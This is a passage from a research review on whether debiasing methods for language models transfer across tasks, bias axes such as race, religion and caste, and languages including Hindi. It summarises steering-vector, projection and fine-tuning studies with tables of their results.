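[cos(g, r) − cos(g, o) cos(r, o)] / √{[1 − cos²(g, o)][1 − cos²(r, o)]}

Suppose the gender and religion vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If each has a similarity of 0.5 with the offence direction, removing that direction from both leaves a similarity of 0.73, so offence explains little of what they share. If each has a similarity of 0.85 with it, only 0.28 remains. The same calculation would work for a race vector and a caste vector. The neurons that Gamboa and colleagues found in common between axes don't settle whether the overlap comes from offence, since a neuron that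 responds to offensive text could appear on every axis's list.

A shared ability to recognise prejudice could be useful. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help a model answer questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" They needed only 45 questions, covering gender, race and religion, to find these neurons. They then multiplied the neurons' activity while the model ran, instead of suppressing neurons that produce biased answers. They report that the benefit carried over between kinds of bias and between demographic groups, with little loss of general ability.

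Researchers could extend this method to caste by changing one word in each question, then compare the neurons found with race questions to those found with caste questions. Some of these neurons may only help the model answer "yes" or "no". To show that the race neurons also affect caste bias, changing them would have to reduce that bias more than changing neurons found with ordinary yes-or-no questions does.

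### When a race representation fails on another task

All of this assumes that a model represents race in much the same way wherever race comes up. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. The models had to accept or reject invented university and job applicants. Only the applicant's first name, such as Connor or Lakesha, suggested a race.

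The researchers searched for a *race subspace*, a set of directions that together carry the race inferred from the name. They took the hidden states of two applicants, s and t, and swapped only the part inside a candidate subspace:

h(t) → Ph(t) + Rh(s)

As in INLP, R keeps the part inside the subspace and P keeps the rest. If the subspace encodes race, the decision about t should match the one the model would make if t had s's name. The best subspaces in Gemma produced this match for 85% of admissions decisions and 84% of hiring decisions. The best figure in LLaMA was about 72%.

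To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan either erased the subspace or replaced each applicant's component in it with the average over all races. To measure bias, they gave each set of qualifications to four applicants of different races, counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions. They multiplied this by 100 and averaged it over all the sets. A set scores 0 if all four applicants get the same decision, 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if the decisions split evenly.

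Averaging the admissions subspace reduced Gemma's hiring score by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67, which means the share of profiles where race changed the decision fell from roughly 16% to 6%. But erasing a random subspace also reduced the score, to 3.95, so much of the improvement did not depend on finding the subspace that represents race. The table lists this result with the other transfers Nguyen and Tan tried in Gemma.

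| Subspace found with | Applied to | Score before | After averaging race | After erasing a random subspace | Change in acceptance rate from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4 points |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 13.32 | 0 points |
| Profile as a paragraph | Profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37 points |
| Profile as a list | Profile as a paragraph | 10.94 | 6.44 | 11.99 | +2 points |
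| Race implied by a name | Race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | +21 points |
| Race stated outright | Race implied by a name | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | +12 points |

In the third row, Gemma treated the races alike because it now rejected nearly everyone, as the last column shows, so this result isn't a success. In the fifth row, averaging the entire hidden state worked almost as well (5.05), so the race subspace added little. The clearest successes are the transfers from lists to paragraphs and from stated race to names, but neither worked as well in reverse. A representation of race that depends on whether the profile has bullet points is unlikely to represent social rank in general.

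In LLaMA, the subspaces did not transfer usefully. The admissions subspace reduced the hiring score from 27.70 to 0, but only because the model accepted every applicant. Even the subspace found with hiring decisions failed on hiring, raising the score from 26.79 to 37.84. Before the intervention, LLaMA accepted 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names, whereas Gemma favoured White names. A vector built from American stereotypes might therefore not match the bias that affects a particular model's decisions.

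If a race representation can fail on another task about race, no one can assume that it will work on caste. A test on caste also needs to erase a random subspace of the same size for comparison, because the representations in Gemma take up 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Erasing that many dimensions at random removes, on average, about 24% of the squared length of any direction, including a caste direction that has nothing to do with race.

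### Recentring before calling a transfer a failure

Some failures may have a simpler cause than a different representation. Averaging worked better than erasure when Nguyen and Tan moved the admissions subspace to hiring. Erasure raised the score to 12.22 and cut the acceptance rate by 56 points. The two operations differ by one term:

erasure: h → h − Rh

averaging: h → h − Rh + Rm

Here m is the average hidden state over applicants of all races in the new task. Both methods remove the differences between applicants inside the subspace. Erasure also sets every applicant's component in the subspace to zero, which may be far from its usual values in that task.

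Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, found the same problem with gender. They found a gender vector in the small model Qwen-1.8B and applied it to new sentences in which the model had to fill in a pronoun. A sentence's position along the vector still predicted the model's pronoun bias, with a correlation of 0.82. But most sentences lay on the female side of zero, including many for which the model preferred a male pronoun, so the correction left much of the male bias in place. Subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the new sentences helped, but making the correction stronger did not.

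The same could happen with caste. Suppose sentences about Brahmins lie at 5 along a race vector, sentences about Dalits at 3 and neutral sentences at 4. Erasure would move both castes to 0, far from neutral, and the output could get worse for both. Recentring would move them to 4 instead. A researcher who doesn't recentre could wrongly conclude that the vector contains no information about caste, when the neutral point is just not at 0.

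*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) reports newer evidence of transfer between tasks, but in a different kind of model. It improved fairness across several prediction tasks in TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. Race can have its own column in a table, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a name or the wording of a paragraph. Caste cues in text are closer to the cases where transfer failed in Gemma.

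The term "race vector" also refers to different things. Lu and Rimsky contrasted stereotypical with anti-stereotypical answers, so their vector could in principle contain something common to all prejudice. The subspace from Nguyen and Tan encodes the race a name suggests, and there is little reason to expect it to distinguish the surnames Paswan and Sharma. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a race vector built from sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English, so that vector depends on a difference between American dialects. A vector built from stereotypes has the best chance of also capturing caste prejudice.

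### Nine vectors and their average

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made a separate vector for each of nine BBQ axes, including race, religion, nationality and socioeconomic status. They used pairs of instructions such as "You are very accepting" and "You are very prejudiced", each followed by the same question or writing task. An automatic search tried 50 combinations of wording, questions and steering strength for each axis and kept the one with the highest BBQ accuracy. They also averaged the nine vectors into one.

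The average did better on religion than the religion vector did in all three models:

| Model | BBQ religion accuracy, no steering | With the religion vector | With the average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.5% | 66.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.8% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.2% | 80.7% | 81.1% |

Only one ninth of the average comes from the religion vector, so the vectors for other axes must help with religion. Combining the training examples worked much worse than combining the vectors. A single vector made from all nine sets of examples reduced accuracy on all of BBQ from 53.6% to 40.5% in Mistral and from 75.9% to 69.5% in Llama.

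Siddique and colleagues then tried each vector on two sets of questions that combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status. They had not used these sets to choose the vectors, which makes this a fairer test. Accuracy rose in 45 of the 54 combinations of vector, model and question set: all 18 in Mistral, 16 of 18 in Llama and 11 of 18 in Qwen. On the questions combining race and gender, the religion vector raised accuracy from 80.0% to 87.5% in Llama but lowered it slightly in Qwen, from 86.6% to 86.3%.

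Whether a vector's axis matched the questions seemed to matter little. In Mistral, the disability vector raised accuracy on the race and gender questions from 55.0% to 71.7%, more than the race vector (68.4%) or the gender vector (70.8%). This suggests that the vectors share a general effect, possibly because the words the method uses, "accepting" and "prejudiced", name no group, so each vector may mostly encode an instruction to be fair. But in Mistral's middle layers, the race vector was most similar to the nationality vector, and the gender vector to the sexuality vector, so the vectors also contain some information about their own axes.

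A general instruction to be fair might also reduce caste bias, if the model classifies caste prejudice as prejudice. But as with the BBQ score, accuracy may improve because the model declines to answer more often, rather than because the stereotype is weaker. In one example, steering changed Llama's answer about who was driving a speeding car from "David Li" to "Can't answer".

The effect may be even less specific than caution. *CogBias* (2026) reports a similar experiment with errors of reasoning instead of social prejudice. Directions found for one family of errors reduced the others almost equally well, but directions at right angles to the learned ones did about as well in both models and on all four families. The study concludes that any sufficiently large disturbance lowered the bias scores. A race vector that reduces caste bias would therefore be little evidence of transfer without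 a placebo vector for comparison.

Experiments that retrain a model give similar results and raise the same doubts. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) applies a debiasing method only to gender and race in BERT and two related encoders, but scores on CrowS-Pairs also shifted for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. In TinyBERT, the share of stereotypical choices over the whole test fell from 58% to 46%, past the neutral value of 50%. Because it overshot, the method may be steering the model away from stereotypical sentences in general.

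*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias sometimes reduced other kinds and sometimes made them worse. The largest improvements and the largest harms were both in religion bias. Models may not separate religion from race very well, or the religion scores may have moved more because StereoSet has few religion items. The caste set in INDIAN-BHED is also small, so its scores could shift for the same reason.

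### Religion, violence and place

A religion vector seems a better starting point for Indian prejudice than a race vector, since the axis of bias at least stays the same. But it may reflect the places and conflicts that a model's training text connects with each religion. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, examined this using sparse features from five models. They entered short sentences such as "This is the Quran" and recorded the 20 most active features for each. They did the same for sentences about terrorism and extremism, then counted how many features each religion shared with those sentences.

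Islam shared the most features with violence in every model. In Gemma-2-9B it shared 22, while Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism each shared 17. The difference was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where Islam shared 12, Hinduism 10 and the others 11 each. Since every religion shares nearly the same number of features with violence, many of those features may respond only to the sentence frame "This is".

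Simbeck and Mahran also searched for words such as "terrorism" and "shooting" in the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features. In Llama-3.1-8B, these words appeared in 4.4% of the texts for Hinduism and 3.2% of those for Islam. Hinduism had the strongest link to violence by this measure, although it had the weakest by the other measure in the same model. News reports about communal violence in India could produce this link without any stereotype that Hindus are violent, because such reports may describe Hindus as victims.

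The same texts connected Hinduism and Buddhism mainly with Asia, and Islam most strongly with the Middle East. A religion vector might therefore also encode geography, in which case a vector for American stereotypes about Muslims could contain a Middle Eastern component that has little to do with Muslims in Uttar Pradesh. Simbeck and Mahran did not change any of the features, so their results show which concepts occur together inside the models but not whether those links affect the models' answers.

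In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) did intervene on stereotypes, in their case about countries. They added an invented word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word, so that it stood for a country whose people had one trait, such as always being late. The word reliably triggered the stereotype. This helped them find the attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that favoured the biased answer. They then either set those heads to zero or steered the model with a vector.

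The researchers tested the result on 45 stereotypes that they had not used to find the heads, including "Indian people love discounts". Another model rated the answers from 0 (no stereotype) to 3. The average rating for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.45 to 0.17 with a prompt against stereotypes, and to 0.15 when the researchers also removed the heads. Removing the heads had a larger effect in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the average fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with the prompt and to 0.09 with both. Combining steering with the prompt lowered the average to 0.03 in both models.

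Removing random heads also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rating, which limits what can be concluded about that model. On the stereotypes used in the search, its rating fell from 1.49 to 1.22 when random heads were removed, and to 1.14 when the removed heads were those found only with the invented word. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rating fell from 1.34 to 1.19 and 0.91 respectively, which is better evidence that the chosen heads carry stereotypes.

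Islam and colleagues conclude that existing biases share a common space inside the model, and their evidence supports this for stereotypes about nationality. They also reduced gender, race and religion bias, but they had trained on examples of those same biases. They found that averaging steering vectors from different biases gave an unstable direction, although averaging had worked well for Siddique and colleagues. A component that encodes beliefs about all Indians does not necessarily encode prejudice between groups within India.

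### Safeguards that depend on recognising race

Safety training can reduce a model's bias when a question names a race but increase it when the question only hints at one. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the safety-trained version. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed that black goes with a revolver and white with a wallet. Others asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with such items, without mentioning people.

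On the direct questions, safety training reduced the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the matching task, it increased the share from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random matching would give 50%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of the two colour words, the safety-trained model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the cause in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the hidden state of "black" or "white" from the matching task into a question that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. They subtracted the average change in the probability of "race" from the average change in the probability of "color":

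race-blind score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

The safety-trained model scored 0.19, so the copied state mostly meant colour. It scored −0.35 with names, which it did represent as racial. The base model scored −0.02, so both meanings were about equally present. The researchers propose that representing race activates safeguards against biased answers, and that these safeguards do not activate when the model reads "black" as a colour.

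Sun and colleagues tested this by making race more prominent. Replacing the hidden states of "black" and "white" with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in early layers. Training the model to treat ambiguous uses of the words as racial reduced biased matches to 42.4%. These results are good evidence that recognising race reduces the bias, but weaker evidence about the safeguard itself, which the researchers did not locate. Some of the original bias may also come from the old, non-racial association of the colour black with evil. The researchers count this as bias because readers can reasonably take it as racial.

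### A prediction for caste cues the model does not recognise

Caste cues resemble the ambiguous words in that experiment. A surname, a sacred thread or a trade such as leather-working can suggest a caste to an Indian reader while a model represents it only as a name, a piece of clothing or a job. If safeguards activate only when a model represents the protected group, they should fail for these cues. This prediction comes from experiments on race, and no one appears to have tested it on caste.

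The prediction requires that the cue still has a negative or positive association for the model. A model that has never connected a rare surname with anything has no caste bias to express. A trade like leather-working is different, because the model may associate it with dirt or low status without representing caste at all. This gives three cases:

| What the model represents | Example | Predicted caste bias |
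|---|---|---|
| Caste, stated outright | The word "Dalit" | Low, if safety training covers caste |
| A stereotype, but not caste | Leather-working | High |
| Neither | A rare surname | None |

Comparing questions that name Dalits with questions that only imply caste, by mentioning a leather-worker, could help show whether race and caste share a representation of prejudice or only a signal that text is offensive. If a race vector from a chat model carries mainly the offence signal, it should affect the questions that name Dalits more, because the questions about a leather-worker may not trigger that signal. If the vector carries prejudice itself, such as a link between low status and crime, it should affect both kinds of question.

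Existing results fit part of the prediction. In ImplicitBBQ, Vedula and colleagues found much more bias when prompts implied a group through cues than when they named it, and caste had the highest score of any axis. But they measured only the models' answers, and the models may have represented caste well even when their answers were biased. Nawale and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, unlike GPT-4o, almost never refused to choose in negative scenarios that named the castes. Llama may have few safeguards against caste bias, in which case helping it recognise a caste cue would not reduce that bias.

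A researcher could test the prediction with Sun and colleagues' method. The researcher would first copy the hidden state of "leather-worker" from a biased answer into a question that asks whether the word refers to a caste or only a job. The researcher would then replace that state with one from a sentence that makes the caste meaning explicit, and measure the bias again. A fall in bias would support the prediction. It would also be a reason not to erase caste from a model's hidden states, since doing so could remove the information its safeguards need.

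## Applying debiasing learned in English to other languages

The experiments on race, religion and caste varied the type of bias and were mostly in English. Other researchers have tested whether correcting a model with English text reduces the same type of bias in other languages, from French to Thai. Bias often fell, but most of these tests used translated American stereotypes, and none measured caste bias.

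### What carries over from English

Debiasing training in English can change a model's Hindi output only if the two languages share something inside the model, and what they must share depends on the debiasing method.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects how the model processes Hindi if Hindi text passes through the changed weights. In *counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA), researchers swap group words in ordinary text, for example turning "he" into "she", and train the model on both versions. *Dropout regularization* also continues training, but it switches off random parts of the network, which makes the model less likely to rely on narrow associations.

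Preference training also changes the weights, but it uses pairs of answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) gives the model a prompt with a preferred completion y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a completion, and P₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only raises the probability of good text, so it doesn't show the model what to avoid.

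Projection methods change a model's hidden states but not its weights. *SentenceDebias* collects English sentences containing words such as "he" or "church", creates versions with those words swapped, and finds the main direction along which the hidden states differ. It then removes that direction from every hidden state, in any language. INLP also removes directions, but finds them by repeatedly training classifiers. Either method can work in Hindi only if the Hindi hidden states encode the difference along the same directions.

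### Early results in mBERT

In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) compared five debiasing methods in mBERT. They took three random samples of 40 CrowS-Pairs items in English, French, German and Dutch, and measured how far the share of stereotypical choices was from 50%. Across all combinations of training and test language, SentenceDebias reduced this distance by an average of 13%, dropout by 10% and INLP by 1%, while CDA had almost no effect.

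When the researchers computed the SentenceDebias direction from English, the distance from 50% fell from 17.7 to 15.1 points in Dutch and from 9.3 to 6.6 in German, but rose from 6.1 to 7.8 in English. Reusens and colleagues attribute such increases to *overcompensation*, in which a correction pushes an almost neutral model past 50% in the other direction. Chance could also explain the English result, because a model with no preference would on average land about 6 points from 50% in a sample of 40. There may therefore have been no English bias to correct. Religious bias often fell little in any language.

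### Larger reductions in Thai than in English

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, found much larger reductions in XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual encoder. They machine-translated 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items about gender, race, nationality and religion into Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. For each sentence s they computed PS(s), the summed log probability of the words that both versions of a pair share. Their normalized bias score (NBS) compares a sentence with its altered version s′:

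NBS = average of |PS(s) − PS(s′)| / W

W is the average size of PS over all the sentences and languages. They then applied three corrections learned from English Wikipedia and measured

reduction = (NBS before − NBS after) / NBS before × 100%

The last column of the table applies the SentenceDebias reduction to the starting score.

| Language | NBS before | Reduction with CDA | Reduction with dropout | Reduction with SentenceDebias | NBS after SentenceDebias |
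|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.1 | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% | 28.8 |
| Chinese | 50.8 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% | 31.5 |
| Russian | 38.3 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% | 29.2 |
| Thai | 63.4 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% | 41.6 |
| Indonesian | 50.4 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% | 38.8 |

CDA lost at least half its effect outside English, whereas SentenceDebias worked at least as well in the other four languages as in English. Zhou and Lu suggest that the languages share a bias subspace. SentenceDebias erased only the strongest direction here, so a shared subspace would fit Gonen and colleagues' finding that the strongest gender directions in mBERT are also the most widely shared.

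However, NBS measures the size of a preference but not its direction. Suppose three pairs have differences of +4, +4 and −2, where a positive number favours the stereotype. The average size is 3.3, and the model prefers the stereotype in two of the three pairs. If a projection halves every difference, the average size falls to 1.7, but the model still prefers the stereotype in the same two pairs, so a score based on the share of stereotypical choices would not improve.

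This could help explain why SentenceDebias did so little in a newer model. Peng and colleagues tested Aya Expanse 8B by measuring how often it made stereotypical choices. When they applied an English SentenceDebias direction to its hidden states, the share of stereotypical choices in French moved only from 16.9 to 16.1 points away from 50%, and the share in Dutch stayed 16.1 points away. The two experiments also used different kinds of model, so the scoring may not be the only reason.

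### Debiasing in a space that languages share

Peng and colleagues suspected that the directions failed to transfer because Aya Expanse represents languages separately. When they plotted the hidden states of 100 sentences and their translations, the points clustered by language instead of by meaning. They therefore built a new space in which translations lie close together and erased the bias there.

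They started with 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each available in English, French, German and Dutch. Every pairing of two languages gave them 917,628 sentence pairs. They averaged the model's last hidden states over each sentence and trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One encoder, shared by all four languages, compresses the average to 128 numbers. Each language has its own decoder, which turns those numbers back into a hidden state. For a sentence x and its translation y, the training loss has four parts:

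loss = L(x → x) + L(y → y) + L(x → y) + L(y → x)

The first two measure how well the network rebuilds each sentence's own hidden state. The other two measure how well it produces the translation's hidden state, which forces the 128 numbers to represent what the two sentences share. To debias a sentence, the researchers encode it, erase the bias directions in the shared space, and decode the result.

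The table shows the distance from 50% in percentage points, averaged over gender, race and religion, with all corrections learned in English.

| Test language | Before | INLP on hidden states | INLP in shared space | SentenceDebias on hidden states | SentenceDebias in shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
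| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

In Dutch, INLP slightly increased bias when applied directly but reduced it by 64% when applied in the shared space. The lowest scores are about what a model with no preference would get by chance, if the researchers calculated the distance separately for each 40-item sample before averaging.

As with neuron suppression, the bias score could fall because the method damages the model, since compressing thousands of numbers to 128 discards information. Accuracy on three standard English tasks changed by about 1% or less, which is evidence against serious damage in English. A more direct control would be to run the hidden states through the autoencoder without erasing anything. If bias fell almost as much, the compression would account for most of the improvement.

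For Indian religions, the method would also need different words. The English list contains terms for Jews, Christians and Muslims, such as "torah", "church" and "imam", but none for Hindus, Sikhs, Jains or Buddhists. The resulting direction might separate Muslims from Christians but miss a prejudice that separates Muslims from Hindus. Caste poses a further problem because the shared space keeps what translations have in common. Compression could remove a surname that signals caste only to Indian readers, along with the information needed to correct that bias.

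### Fine-tuning chatbots in English

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) is the broadest study of fine-tuning. The researchers evaluated seven chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and covered 20 languages across all their tests. Three models often replied in the wrong language before any correction. Llama 3, for example, answered non-English prompts in the same language only 15% of the time. The researchers excluded these three models and fine-tuned the other four.

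For supervised fine-tuning they used Panda, a set of about 95,000 sentences in which human annotators changed a person's gender, race or age, for example from "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". For DPO they used BiasDPO, which has 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion with a biased and an unbiased completion for each. They tested the models on translated versions of CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ.

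The table shows how often each model chose the stereotypical sentence before fine-tuning. The figures for other languages are averages.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, English | CrowS-Pairs, other languages | StereoSet, English | StereoSet, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 67.3% | 57.9% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| Aya Expanse | 67.8% | 59.5% | 61.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8% | 62.2% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
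| Llama 3.1 | 68.1% | 59.3% | 66.1% | 57.4% |

Fine-tuning on the Panda dataset reduced bias in languages other than English on all three tests in nearly every case. Little improvement was possible on StereoSet, because the average scores started only 2 to 7 points above 50%, the score for an unbiased model. DPO reduced bias on all three tests only in the two Aya models, and it worked better in English than in other languages.

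The difference seems to come from the data as much as the method. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from BiasDPO did not reduce bias effectively, and BiasDPO is far smaller than Panda. DPO with a larger set of 25,000 prompts reduced toxic language such as insults and threats. Average toxicity outside English, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.54 to 0.32 in Aya 23 and from 0.54 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning on non-toxic text increased toxicity.

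### Does the amount of pretraining data predict transfer?

Neplenbroek and colleagues report that a correction transfers better to languages with more pretraining data. Larger drops in bias or toxicity scores correlated with more data, which they estimated from each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

For toxicity, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.60 in the Gemma and Llama models, including versions without chat training, but close to zero in the Aya models. The evidence of a correlation is much weaker for bias, where values ranged from −0.55 to +0.40 and only one model had a statistically significant result. In both versions of Gemma, bias tended to fall less in languages with more data. The test used only eight languages besides English, which is too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably. Similarity to English in grammar, language family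 or geography did not predict transfer for either toxicity or bias.

Hindi is one of the 20 languages, but it appears only in the tests of toxicity and general ability. None of the three bias tests had a Hindi version, so this study provides no direct evidence about bias in Hindi.

### Axes that the training data left out

Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared types of bias in Llama 3.1. On StereoSet, debiasing with Panda reduced gender bias in all six languages tested. Stereotypes about professions, which Panda does not address directly, followed a similar pattern, probably because many of them involve gender. Racial bias fell in English, Korean and Turkish, and slightly in Spanish, but not in French or German. Panda does not cover religion, and religious bias fell only in English and Spanish.

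Training on BiasDPO, which covers gender, race and religion, did not substantially reduce bias on any of these axes in Llama 3.1, as measured by StereoSet. More surprisingly, on the translated BBQ questions, Panda reduced only age and gender bias in English, but in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish it also reduced bias on most of the other axes. If the correction had reached those axes through shared representations, it should also have affected them in English. Panda may instead have impaired the model in the other languages, although the researchers had removed questions that the model could not answer when ordinary first names replaced the groups.

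Neither dataset covers caste. The StereoSet results for religion suggest that an omitted type of bias may decrease in one language but not in another, so a reduction in caste bias in English might not carry over to Hindi.

### Less biased, but in the wrong language

Neplenbroek and colleagues measured four other abilities:

| Ability | Measure |
|---|---|
| Language consistency | Share of continuations written entirely in the language of the prompt |
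| Fluency | How predictable another model finds the text |
| Diversity | Share of distinct words in the continuation that were not in the prompt |
| Question answering | Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test |

Fine-tuning on Panda sharply reduced question answering performance and language consistency outside English, and made the models' writing less diverse. Language consistency did not fall in the same way in English. DPO on BiasDPO made the Aya models less fluent but their writing more diverse. Whenever debiasing transferred to another language, at least one of these measures got worse.

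Llama 3.1 continued one German prompt with toxic text. After training in English to reduce toxicity, it continued the same prompt with non-toxic text that was not in German. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet would not detect this problem because they compare the probabilities of given sentences and don't require the model to write anything. A chatbot could score better on a Hindi caste test of the same type even if it had started to answer Hindi speakers in English.

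Most of the drop in bias from training on Panda, and much of the damage, occurred in the first 20% to 30% of training. Stopping early would save computing time but might not avoid the damage. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use it in, especially if that language has little pretraining data.

Debiasing can also make a model less accurate about a culture. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) used prompts instead of fine-tuning to reduce bias in Japanese. Accuracy on questions about Japanese cultural common sense tended to fall as bias fell, and it fell most with the prompts that reduced bias most.

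### Gender bias in Indian languages

The closest test to an Indian setting concerns gender. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, adapted a test called DisCo to Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. A model fills the blank in templates such as "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}", where {PERSON} is a male or female Indian name. The score is the fraction of blanks where the answers depend on gender.

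For training, the researchers selected 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences containing India-related keywords and swapped gendered words and Indian first names. They then translated the results into the six languages and applied CDA with different combinations.

| CDA training data | XLM-RoBERTa, English | XLM-RoBERTa, Hindi | XLM-RoBERTa, average of six Indian languages | IndicBERT, average of six Indian languages |
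|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The test language | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The test language and English | – | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Debiasing XLM-RoBERTa in English lowered its bias score by 0.17 in English, by an average of only 0.04 in the Indian languages, and not at all in Hindi. The training sentences concerned India and included Indian names, so American content cannot explain the difference. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that transfer from English is limited.

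In the third row, training XLM-RoBERTa in the test language itself did no better on average than training it in English. The small effect in Hindi may therefore come less from the transfer between languages than from having too few training sentences (20,000) or from errors in the machine translation. The combined sets worked better, but they were also larger. Training on 40,000 English sentences would show how much of their advantage over English came from adding another language and how much from adding data.

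*Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also found benefits from combining languages, but not for every type of bias. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa on swapped text in five languages and added prompts that help the model suppress biased words. On a translated CrowS-Pairs, this combination reduced the average distance from 50% for religion from 15.6 to 5.2 points, while ordinary CDA reduced it to 10.4. For race, the combination increased the distance from 7.8 to 12.4 points. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

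### Steering political answers in Urdu and Punjabi

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) used steering vectors in Urdu and Punjabi to correct political bias, meaning a model's lean to the left or right on economic questions and towards liberty or authority on social ones. This differs from caste prejudice, since a model could be neutral on both kinds of question and still be prejudiced against Dalits.

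Researchers built pairs of opposing answers from the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and trained a classifier at each of five layers to separate the two sides. They used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors, which they could also average across layers. In Urdu, steering moved Mistral 7B's economic score from 2.5 to 0, which is neutral, and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score moved from −1.0 to 0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2.

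Nadeem and colleagues computed a separate vector for each language, so these results are not evidence of transfer from English. They do suggest that researchers can build a vector directly in a South Asian language if an English one fails. Quality can suffer, though, as it did when the averaged vector steered economic answers in Punjabi. Part of the evaluation also counted political keywords:

bias = (left or progressive words − right or conservative words) / all listed words

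An answer with none of the listed words scores 0, the same as a balanced answer, so steering could appear to remove political bias by making the model vague. A caste test that counted insulting words would have the same weakness.

### What translated tests measure

These debiasing experiments all used translated American items, except for the studies of prompts in Japanese, gender in Indian languages, and politics in Urdu and Punjabi. If training in English reduces bias on such items in Thai, the correction has probably transferred between languages. But the stereotypes are still American, so the result does not test whether the correction also transfers to the prejudices of other societies. Neplenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably miss biases specific to other regions, and Zhou and Lu mention a similar limitation.

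Even the evidence about language is less secure than it looks, because translation alone can change a bias score. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten open models on 362 English items, mostly from StereoSet and BBQ, and on translations of those items into seven languages, including Hindi. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, the average score fell from 0.536 in English to 0.506 in Hindi without any debiasing.

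The preference remaining in Hindi is so small that a correction could show little effect. Removing it would change the average by 0.006, while rewording the English items typically changed the average by 0.008. Kumar estimates that detecting a difference of 0.02 in one model would take about 850 items per language. Reusens and Peng used samples of 40, which can detect only much larger effects.

The low Hindi average does not mean that the models had no preferences. They often preferred different sentences from the ones they preferred in English. Kumar measured how well a model's score on an item predicted its score on a changed version:

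| Change to the item | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| English item reworded in English | 0.48 |
| English item translated, average of seven languages | 0.23 |
| Accurate translations only | 0.27 |
| Hindi item reworded in Hindi | 0.84 |

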